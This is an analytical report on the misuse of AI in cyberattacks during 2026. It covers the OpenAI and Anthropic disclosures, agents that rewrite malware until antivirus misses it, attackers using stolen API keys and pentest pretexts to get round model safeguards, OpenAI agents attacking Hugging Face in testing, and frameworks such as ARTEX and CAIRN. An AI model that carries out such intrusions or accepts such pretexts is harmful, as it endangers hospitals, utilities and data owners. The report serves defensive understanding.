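If flaws appear evenly through the year, each fix is ready on the day of disclosure, and attackers start using each flaw exactly 1.6 days after disclosure, the hospital fixes a flaw in time only if its next update falls within those 1.6 days. With a 30-day update cycle, that happens for about 5% of flaws. The other 95% stay open to attack for up to 28.4 days, averaging 14.2 days. Across all flaws, including those fixed in time, the average exposure is about 13 days.

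| Time between updates | Flaws fixed before first exploitation | Average exposure per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 5% | about 13 days |
| 365 days | about 0.4% | about 181 days |

With the Zero Day Clock's 2020 figure, both organisations would have fixed every flaw in time, because 1.3 years is longer than either interval. That result is unrealistically good because the calculation applies the average to every flaw. An average of 1.3 years can include many flaws that attackers used within days and a few that they first used after several years. This distorts the 2020 result much more than the 2026 one.

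The 2026 result depends less on exactly how fast attackers are. If they exploited every flaw on the day it was disclosed, the hospital's average exposure would rise only from about 13 days to 15. Once attackers need less than two days, the time between updates determines nearly all of the exposure. Fixing slow patching therefore matters more than whether AI makes attackers even faster.

Attackers never exploit most flaws, and the 1.6-day average covers only the ones they do. As an illustration, if a plant's systems had 100 new flaws a year, attackers exploited five of them, and the plant patched only at a yearly shutdown, it would have about 2.5 exploited, unpatched flaws on an average day. The hospital would average about 0.2, equivalent to having one such flaw about one day in five. Even a small number of exploited flaws can therefore leave an organisation that patches slowly exposed almost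 all the time.

First exploitation means the first attack on anyone, anywhere, so a particular hospital may face its first attempt weeks later or never. A controller that outsiders cannot reach faces much less risk than the table shows. But the calculation leaves out zero-days, which have no fix to install, such as the one Google traced to AI in May.

Faster patching would also have done little about some of the weaknesses in the cases above. The Polish controllers accepted default passwords, and the Iranian-linked hackers connected to American controllers that their owners had left open to the internet.

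## August 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and the joint letter

By the end of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published cases of hackers using their models to write attack code and research targets. Anthropic's evidence was stronger and more recent. In OpenAI's clearest hacking cases, which date from 2025, hackers mostly used its models as programming assistants. Claude carried out much of a successful break-in in several of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic did not report that any of these attacks stopped a hospital, factory or power grid from working.

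### What hackers wanted from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the first of three October case studies with that title, describes accounts that probably belonged to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The users wanted help with a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and with programs that steal passwords and avoid detection. OpenAI connected the users to the groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in the criminals' Telegram channel.

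OpenAI wrote in its summary of the case that these people were using AI to build such tools, but in the text it wrote only that they were "attempting" to. IT Brew (2025) reported that the models refused clearly malicious requests that had no legitimate use. Those refusals would not cover the harmless-looking code that Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne had warned about.

OpenAI's second *Cyber Operation* case study concerns Korean-language users who wanted help with malware, phishing and the servers that control infected computers. Their activity overlapped with what the security firm Trellix described in a report on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the users new abilities.

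The best-supported case is in OpenAI's third *Cyber Operation* case study, about users whose interests matched those of Chinese intelligence. Their activity overlapped with that of two groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity had already suspected one group of using language models, and OpenAI then found matching activity on its service, a rare instance of evidence from the victims' side and from an AI company pointing to the same hackers.

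OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), published that June, describes more ordinary uses of ChatGPT. Accounts connected to two Chinese hacking groups used it to research vulnerabilities, write scripts, translate and solve technical problems. Google had found similar uses in its Gemini records at the start of 2025.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 were mostly about other kinds of misuse. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mainly covers scams and covert influence operations, in which people spread propaganda under false identities. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that tried to influence American audiences. In August the company disclosed a scam campaign based in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month it disclosed a covert influence operation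 backed by Russian ChatGPT accounts, according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026). In October it disclosed two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI's part of the August warning therefore seems to rest mainly on cases from the year before. In an April 2026 action plan, the company still warned that attackers were using AI to automate reconnaissance and speed up malware development, and that even "capable mid-tier systems" could give them a meaningful advantage. But a general statement like this is weaker evidence than a case that names a group and describes what it asked for.

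### The 832 accounts Anthropic banned

As of August 2026, Anthropic's most recent study was *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from June. Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

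| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing for an attack, and few used Claude to navigate a network they had already entered. ATT&CK's category for damage, such as encrypting or destroying data, made up 2.8% of the activity. Guru and colleagues gave no figure for requests about industrial equipment, which MITRE covers in a separate catalogue.

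They also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. Because the score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who writes working malware but has no known victim can still score highly. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means a higher average score is not evidence of more harm.

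The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations. They may be right, but the attackers' use of Claude changed much less than the scores. The median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves, and use in the later stages of an attack stayed rare. If many accounts were near the boundary between low and medium, a small change would have moved many of them across it. Anthropic acknowledged that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

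The study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The sample can't show this, because Anthropic picked these accounts for having enough detail to analyse.

Guru and colleagues wrote that the group behind the Chinese spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". Anthropic had earlier described the victims as technology companies and government agencies. Guru and colleagues did not identify the infrastructure or claim that the spies reached any physical equipment, so the description could fit a telecommunications company's office network.

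### Break-ins carried out with Claude

Anthropic released a much fuller account on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic stressed that it chose the most notable cases, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. This supports Joyce's statement to Congress that attackers did not need a breakthrough model.

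In one operation, hackers spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on companies that make drones. They used Claude to build malware and phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

They also used AI agents to get their malware past antivirus software. When a security product recognised the malware, the agents changed it and tested it again until the product no longer did. When defenders publish a new detection, attackers normally have to spend time rewriting their tools. If the rewriting takes almost no time, the detection barely slows them down. Anthropic wrote that attackers could now stay ahead of detections "at least in theory". The qualification is justified, because disguising a file does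 not hide what an intruder does after it runs, such as copying an entire mailbox.

The spies took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance.

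**A Chinese search for zero-days.** In the second case, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, including some in energy, healthcare and manufacturing. Their AI agents studied the software inside security products and network equipment, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

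This largely answers a question left open by Google's case in May. Google had to infer from the style of an exploit that a model had probably helped find the flaw, while Anthropic could watch Claude search. Attackers can clearly use AI to find new flaws in the equipment that protects networks, and hospitals and power companies buy that kind of equipment too.

It is much less clear who the operators worked for. Anthropic called the operation espionage and said it collected documents matching the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of them interviewing for a hacking job at a security company, and Anthropic wrote that their hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. These facts fit students building a portfolio, or contractors doing several kinds of work, about as well as they fit a state operation.

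Anthropic's description also seems inconsistent, because the company reported that the same people had retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps the agents did this without anyone directing them closely.

**Data theft for ransom.** Anthropic suspected that several criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same criminal then copied more than 2,100 login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, criminals used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

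Three hours is less than a night shift, which supports Fabian's warning about how little time defenders have. The 200 customers lost their data through a supplier, a danger TeamPCP's campaign had already shown.

These criminals came closest to physical equipment at an energy company, where they claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic did not confirm this, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. A home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts, so changing electricity demand by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station, would take around 140,000 chargers, all charging at once.

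In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The exploit let the activist create an administrator account without a valid password, and it worked on at least four victims' sites.

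Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the activist discovered the flaw. But the exploit worked against real victims at about the time Google announced one that it may have stopped before use. The activist was one person with no known government support, which makes Joyce's expectation that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use look well founded.

### What the companies can and cannot see

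OpenAI identified hackers largely by matching its users' accounts to other companies' research, through shared servers, email addresses or methods. Anthropic relied more on what the operators revealed while they worked, including nicknames, languages and details of a student's internship. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to check, but it can only find groups that somebody has already described. Anthropic's can find new groups but requires more guesswork about who employs them. Anthropic also wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

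Measuring what AI added is even harder. Anthropic looked at speed, scale and depth, and argued that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled people. This is an informed estimate, since nobody can watch the same hackers do the same job without AI. OpenAI tended to ask more narrowly whether its models gave hackers abilities they could not have had otherwise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers and scammers trying to make existing methods more efficient, rather than building new ones around AI.

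Anthropic also wrote that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. One person could get more work done than before, which was also why Meserole worried about small utilities.

Anthropic's cases also contain more evidence of harm than OpenAI's, probably in part because of how the hackers worked. OpenAI can't see how code is used after someone copies it out of a chatbot. If an agent runs the attack, the result of each command goes back to the model, so the developer may be able to see the stolen records. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI also has a coding agent, so the difference may also reflect what each company chose to publish.

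Anthropic left out two things that would have made the hacking cases more useful. It did not describe any requests that Claude refused, so readers can't judge how often the safeguards worked. It also did not mention invented results, which had been a problem for the spies in its November 2025 case. Several of the newer operators had agents retest or vet findings before using them, which suggests false results were still common but had become easier to filter out.

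Like Google, both companies lose sight of a user who switches to a competitor. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Axios that investigators get "just a glimpse" of such activity (*Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). One group of Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and planned to do other work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again warned that attackers may use different models at different stages.

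A refusal that OpenAI counts as a success may therefore only send the user elsewhere. A company may also underestimate an operation because it sees only the parts that look harmless.

Some hackers use Claude without their own accounts, through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense. Their activity appears under the customer's name. The activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

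A Russian-speaking criminal went further and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal obtained several providers' keys from one AI vendor. The weak point was that vendor, a customer of the AI developers, who have less control over their customers' security than over their own.

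### Open-weight models and the rise in Chinese attacks

In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman estimates that open-weight models, whose private use no AI company can see, are only a few months behind the leading models. Brockman co-founded OpenAI, which has an interest in portraying other companies' models as dangerous, but his estimate is close to Fabian's forecast from the same month. Lawfare cited an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did well on structured hacking tasks compared with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Structured tasks are easier than hacking a real network because they have a clear goal and a solution.

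TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, reported in August 2026 that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and similar models. Dream Security, an Israeli company, described intrusions into Asian government networks. OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly miss the activity covered in these reports.

AI could plausibly have caused the increase. A group with the same staff and working hours can double its attacks if a model halves the time each one takes. Claude did most of the tactical work in the November 2025 campaign, so halving the time seems like a modest estimate, even if open-weight models are less capable and people have to correct the models' mistakes.

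But a rise in attacks after a new tool appears can have other causes. The Chinese government may have ordered more spying, or the groups may have hired more people. A security company that gains customers or improves its detection will also find more attacks, even if the real number has not changed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare groups that adopted the models with similar groups that did not, over the same months. They would also need a reliable way to tell which groups had adopted the models, which is difficult when the models run on the attackers' own computers.

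AI probably contributed to the increase in attacks, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase to it without knowing which kinds of attack increased. AI would be a more convincing explanation if the growth was mostly in phishing and scanning, where models save a lot of labour, than if it was mostly in slow, hands-on intrusions. Twice as many attacks also need not mean twice as many successful break-ins, and the intrusions Dream Security reported were into government networks, not power or water systems.

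### The letter of 27 August

On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter signed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* mainly claims that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and that hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk. The signers also included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and financial firms such as Visa, Mastercard and Citigroup, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*. The letter later had about 150 signers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

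The letter contains requests to four groups:

- **Every organisation** should treat security as an urgent matter for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher standards for the software it buys or builds.
- **Security companies and technology partners** should test defences against what current AI can do, and help operators of critical infrastructure install tools and check repairs.
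- **Governments** should coordinate the response, pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and "impose costs on attackers".
- **Leading AI companies** should provide access to models, funding, training and practical help, especially to infrastructure operators with few resources.

Under the request to organisations, an operator that cannot install a fix without interrupting an essential service should use other protections and check that they work. This is useful for factories and power plants. For example, a plant that can update a controller only once a year could disconnect it from the internet in the meantime. Doing so would have helped in several of the attacks on industrial controllers earlier in the year.

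The signers asked AI companies to give hospitals "responsible model access", a weaker request than the access to their best models reported in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The letter recommends cheaper models for most work and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. That is reasonable advice for a hospital, which probably needs people to install updates more than it needs the best model for finding bugs.

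The evidence for the letter's urgency is mixed. Riley cited CrowdStrike's finding that, in the first half of 2026, attackers picked up 88% of newly published sample exploits within 48 hours. CrowdStrike signed the letter and sells protection, but the figure is in line with other estimates of how fast attackers use new flaws. It does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many attackers used AI.

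The most common criticism of the letter was that its signers committed themselves to nothing. According to Riley, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the letter has no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets. The letter does suggest ways to measure progress, such as how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks, but it sets no numerical targets. It asks AI companies for "significant funding" without specifying an amount or who will pay.

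This is a serious weakness for a letter that describes a window of months. Riley wrote that the list for AI developers was the longest of the four, but it is the shortest in the published text. The companies that know most about the coming models therefore gave other groups more detailed instructions than they gave themselves.

In the letter's defence, more than 100 competitors would probably not have agreed on a budget, and some commitments came separately. A week later, for instance, OpenAI announced an access programme for "frontline defenders", listed on its *Security* page. An open letter can also be useful without pledges if a hospital's security chief can use it to persuade the board to fund repairs.

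Many of the letter's signers sell the technology that makes attacks easier, the products meant to stop them, or both. CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* called OpenAI perhaps the company most directly responsible for the change. The letter appeared a day after OpenAI's full report on a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A reader could fairly ask why OpenAI was telling water utilities to improve their security before showing that it could contain its own models.

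Ten days earlier, Brockman had used the same incident to argue for urgency. He wrote that the agents had combined unknown flaws with leaked passwords, and that every company has serious weaknesses it needs to find before attackers do. He also said OpenAI had at first released its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies later released open-weight models with such abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if OpenAI stopped selling its models, but it does little to answer the complaint that OpenAI helped create the danger and should pay more of the cost.

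Other signers gave less specific reasons. Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, wrote that the security company Sophos had signed because it values openness and sees defence as a shared responsibility. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, told Riley that AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Kelley also warned that a company's own AI agents now give attackers another way in. That complicates the letter's main remedy, which is to give defenders more AI, because a hospital that installs a security agent with access to its whole network must also secure that agent.

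## September to December 2026: AI attack frameworks found in real intrusions

In the three months after the August letter, investigators found that attackers had used AI agents in many real break-ins, often with software published for security testers. Google reported on such attacks on 8 September, 30 October and 16 November, and the FBI issued warnings in November and December. The attackers stole passwords, personal data and access to AI services. No public evidence shows that they used an agent to stop or damage physical equipment.

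### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The main case in the September report came from a Mandiant investigation. An attacker, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computers it uses over the internet. The attacker then built an attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The campaign collected thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours.

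The instructions were text files that guided the agents' scanning and collecting. Techzine reported that the credentials belonged to third parties, so the attacker was using the first victim's cloud to attack others. Those targets would have seen traffic that seemed to come from a legitimate business.

Once the campaign was running, the agents corrected their own errors and repeatedly switched internet addresses without an operator. This matters because an attacker who has to restart a failed scan every twenty minutes can't easily run several campaigns at once or leave one unattended.

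A person still chose the goal and supplied the instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the cloud break-in to the agents as well, but SiliconANGLE and Techzine both report that it happened before the attacker set up the agents. Their version is more likely, because the attacker ran the system inside the already compromised cloud.

Mandiant's evidence of the AI's role is stronger than usual, because files of instructions addressed to agents are hard to explain any other way. The harm is less clear, because the thousands of stolen credentials could belong to a handful of organisations or to hundreds, and many may have been out of date.

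CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026, before Joyce's August interview. She may have had this case in mind when she said the era of autonomous threats had begun.

CyberInsider reported that state-backed hackers, as well as criminals, were building systems that scan targets, handle failures and collect credentials on their own. By November, Google was describing a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for spying. This is a sign of intent and ability, but does not show that the group had used the framework to break into anything.

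ITPro quotes Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a reasonable assumption for a company planning its defences, but it is not a finding. "Some capacity" would include a criminal who uses AI only to translate an email, so readers can't infer from the quote how many attackers use agents.

### Stealing the AI that runs the attack

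Agents use a lot of computing power, and attackers have found ways to make other people pay for it. In September, Google described an intrusion in which an attacker used a leaked GitHub token (a code that gives software access to an account) to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud. The attacker then tried to get more of the processors that run AI models. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* calls this "LLMJacking". Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that attackers were stealing paid AI services and cloud computing, and also targeting companies' own AI systems.

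Amazon found a larger version of the same scheme in November. Several Chinese-linked groups were stealing the keys that give access to AI models and using them to run agents that searched for more keys. Because the model access is stolen, an operation like this needs little money once it has started.

Google usually responds by disabling accounts, which works poorly when the accounts belong to victims. Disabling a hospital's hijacked AI account could cut off a service the hospital uses for its own work, though nobody has reported such a case.

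### ARTEX and how it divides the work

Mandiant and GTIG published their October paper after what Google called "recent intrusions" in which attackers used agentic frameworks against victims. They named the paper after ARTEX, which became the best known of these frameworks within four months of its release.

ARTEX is open-source software that directs a team of AI agents against a target. A developer using the name Autumn-27 put it on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives the date as August and names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within an agreed scope.

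Like HexStrike, ARTEX has no model of its own. It works with whichever model the user connects, including Claude and GPT. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable and did not visibly resist requests described as penetration testing.

The user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX turns the goal into tasks for specialised agents, which issue the commands. If the goal were to get administrator access at a hospital group, for example, one agent might list the group's websites while another tested a portal for its suppliers. If the second agent found a password, the others could try it on every system they had discovered. A single hacker working by hand would have to do these tasks one at a time.

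In October, a China-linked group called VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to a report by the security company CrowdStrike, summarised in *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). The agents worked in a hierarchy and shared what they learned. They changed course when something blocked them and avoided computers with security software that could detect them.

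CrowdStrike described a human operator directing the attack, so it was not fully autonomous. But the operator cannot have directed it closely. Someone working ten hours a day for 11 days would have had about 33 minutes for each of 200 organisations, including time to read what the agents had found. Several people sharing the work would have had more time, but probably not enough to choose every command.

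In one intrusion, the agents used about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for planning alone. That is roughly the length of 10,000 books, although agents read the same notes repeatedly. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, the planning would have cost $280. A professional security test costs at least several times as much, so expense is unlikely to stop many attackers, even if they pay for their own models.

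### What ARTEX did inside victims' networks

According to the FBI's alert, investigators saw ARTEX work well against neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and staff applications. It got in through weak administrator passwords, passwords that developers had left in a website's code, services that required no login, and ordinary programming mistakes. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours.

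In one network the agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in the directory of users and computers, and listed the Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's protection. When they tried to move to the servers that control the Windows network, security software on those servers blocked them. Ordinary defences can therefore still stop a framework that attacks at high speed.

ARTEX also makes so many attempts that it is likely to set off alarms, but the FBI warned that it may finish before anyone has organised a response. The alarms would be little help to a small hospital with nobody watching at night.

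The steps in the FBI's list, from the first scan to movement within the network, concern websites, cloud accounts and office computers. The FBI said attackers had used ARTEX against sectors including energy, healthcare and manufacturing, but access to an energy company's supplier portal does not by itself give an attacker control of its turbines.

Two campaigns stand out for their consequences. In one, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers broke into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and used its cloud backup service to target its customers. Greig reported that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers.

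It isn't clear how many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached. One version of the FBI's alert describes a compromise that "enabled access to more than 2,250" customer accounts. The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted six days after the alert, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. The FBI probably revised its wording. Until it explains the difference, 2,250 is best treated as the number of customers at risk, which may be much larger than the number of victims.

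The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took the code off GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. In early November, the security company Censys counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a different count of 8,427 panels from June to late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer took the code down.

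That would mean about 90% of the known panels appeared after the developer tried to stop people from using ARTEX. Part of the growth may come from researchers searching more once ARTEX was well known, and some panels belong to researchers and security testers. Even so, the withdrawal came too late, as it did with CyberStrikeAI.

### exploit_agent and the race to patch

One case in Google's November report is exploit_agent, a system its researchers found on an exposed server along with stolen data. It was designed to attack computers whose owners had not yet installed an update. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how it works.

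When the maker of a popular program publishes a fix, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Its agents work out what an attacker could have done with the flaw, write an exploit and run it. The system does this continuously, using both leading commercial models and models running on its operator's own machines.

Researchers have compared old and new versions of software for decades, and attackers have learned from patches for about as long. Each flaw used to take a specialist hours or days, so attackers concentrated on the most valuable ones, but an automated system can try them all.

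This matters more than the gain in speed. Attackers were already so fast that even instant attacks would add little to the exposure of an organisation that patches slowly, whereas attacks on a larger number of flaws would add much more. The plant in the earlier illustration patches once a year. If attackers exploited 20 flaws a year instead of five, the plant would have about ten of them unpatched on an average day instead of 2.5.

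It is uncertain how well such systems work. The makers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker can automatically test exploits and discard the broken ones, but the number of failures suggests that many people who ask a model for an exploit don't get a usable one.

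Google identified the operators of exploit_agent only as Russian-speaking, based on Russian comments in the code, including a note on where to enter the keys for the AI models. The stolen data suggests the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Russian comments are easy to fake, but a criminal attacking French entertainment sites has little reason to fake them.

The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and planting web shells, which are hidden programs that let an attacker return through a website. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells. It isn't clear whether agents or people ran these later steps. Nothing that Google and the press have described on the server involved industrial equipment.

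### CAIRN and PentAGI

CAIRN is another open-source framework that coordinates agents to investigate a target and try to break in. In its November report, Google linked it to an attack on the American aerospace sector. Accounts differ on how far the attack got and how many organisations it targeted. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls it an intrusion, while Otto refers to activity "targeting" one organisation. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) describes a campaign against organisations in the sector. It is safest to say that someone used CAIRN against at least one aerospace company. There is no public sign that the attack affected factory production.

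Others have published more about CAIRN than about the aerospace case. The security company NorForge found more than 20 CAIRN control panels that were open to the internet and probably belonged to attackers. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how the panels showed people selecting targets and directing the agents. This is unusually direct evidence of the human role, because NorForge could see the attackers' side of the operation.

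Many other panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who had accidentally exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who found the page. Security-testing tools can therefore endanger a company even when nobody uses them maliciously. If a hospital hires a tester whose framework is badly configured, the weaknesses in its network could become public.

Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported that at least three attackers were using CAIRN to steal money and keep long-term access to victims. The article's summary refers to operations that "hit hundreds", but some of those may have been targets that the attackers never got into, so the headline's figure of over 100 hacked organisations is safer.

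The clearest success rate comes from a campaign by Chinese-speaking attackers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the campaign in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), which appears to cover the same campaign, reports that the attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets.

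That is about 53%, compared with about 13%, if VentureBeat's count of four victims is right, in the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed a year earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer attackers' success, because "access or data" may be a lower standard than Anthropic's "successful intrusions", and small civic groups are easier to break into than large technology companies. But the newer attackers could download a framework instead of having to build their own, as the earlier attackers did.

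PentAGI was the third framework in Google's November report. Someone used a tool based on it to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Scanning is the earliest and easiest part of an attack, and Google did not link the scanning to a known victim. Without CAIRN's record, it would be hard to tell whether this was the start of a serious attack or an experiment.

DiMolfetta also reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. The first two uses are similar to what Google had seen at the start of 2025. Hackers have started using frameworks but still use the older methods.

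### Warnings from the FBI and CISA

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agentic attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the same tools that nearly everyone else would call "AI".

The FBI wrote that since at least October, attackers had used these tools against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ThreatRoundup noted that the notice does not name any victims or give the number of incidents. The evidence in the notice is again about office systems. The attackers' servers held scripts for probing login pages, guessing passwords and collecting information about a widely used personnel system.

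According to the FBI, agents can be recognized by how quickly they make decisions, change failed requests and use newly found passwords. Some ARTEX users left the word "artex" in the label that their software sends to websites. Others used labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan" to look like legitimate testers. Defenders can search for these labels, but attackers can change them in seconds.

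CISA had gone further a few days earlier, reporting that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. This is good evidence that such attacks have reached infrastructure operators, because CISA deals with victims directly and has no security product to sell. But its account is vague, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

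German, Swiss and Italian authorities issued similar alerts. Otto (2026) wrote in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that they all described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

The warnings arrived during a run of failures. In mid-November a Microsoft service went down, the US aviation authority stopped flights across the country for hours, and customers had trouble with several large banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not connected any of these outages to ARTEX, to AI or even to a cyberattack. Some had known technical causes and others were still unexplained at the time, so they do not show that AI agents can disrupt essential services.

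### Whether "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived"

Google used this phrase in a statement accompanying its November report. It could mean that AI systems now carry out long parts of an attack by themselves, or that they attack without any human involvement. The cases support the first meaning much better.

| Case | Steps that agents ran | What a person did | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
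| Credential theft in the September report | Scanning, fixing errors, collecting credentials | Got into the first victim's cloud and supplied instructions | One organisation, plus the owners of the credentials |
| VAPOR PANDA's use of ARTEX | Planning and attempting break-ins, changing course when blocked | Directed the agents | Unclear, with over 200 organisations targeted |
| CAIRN against semiconductor, defence and civic groups | Much of the break-in | Probably chose the targets | 10 |
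| exploit_agent | Comparing software versions, writing and running exploits | Supplied access to AI models | More than one, but Google did not give a number |
| CAIRN against US aerospace | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| PentAGI-based tool in Asia | Scanning | Unclear | None known |

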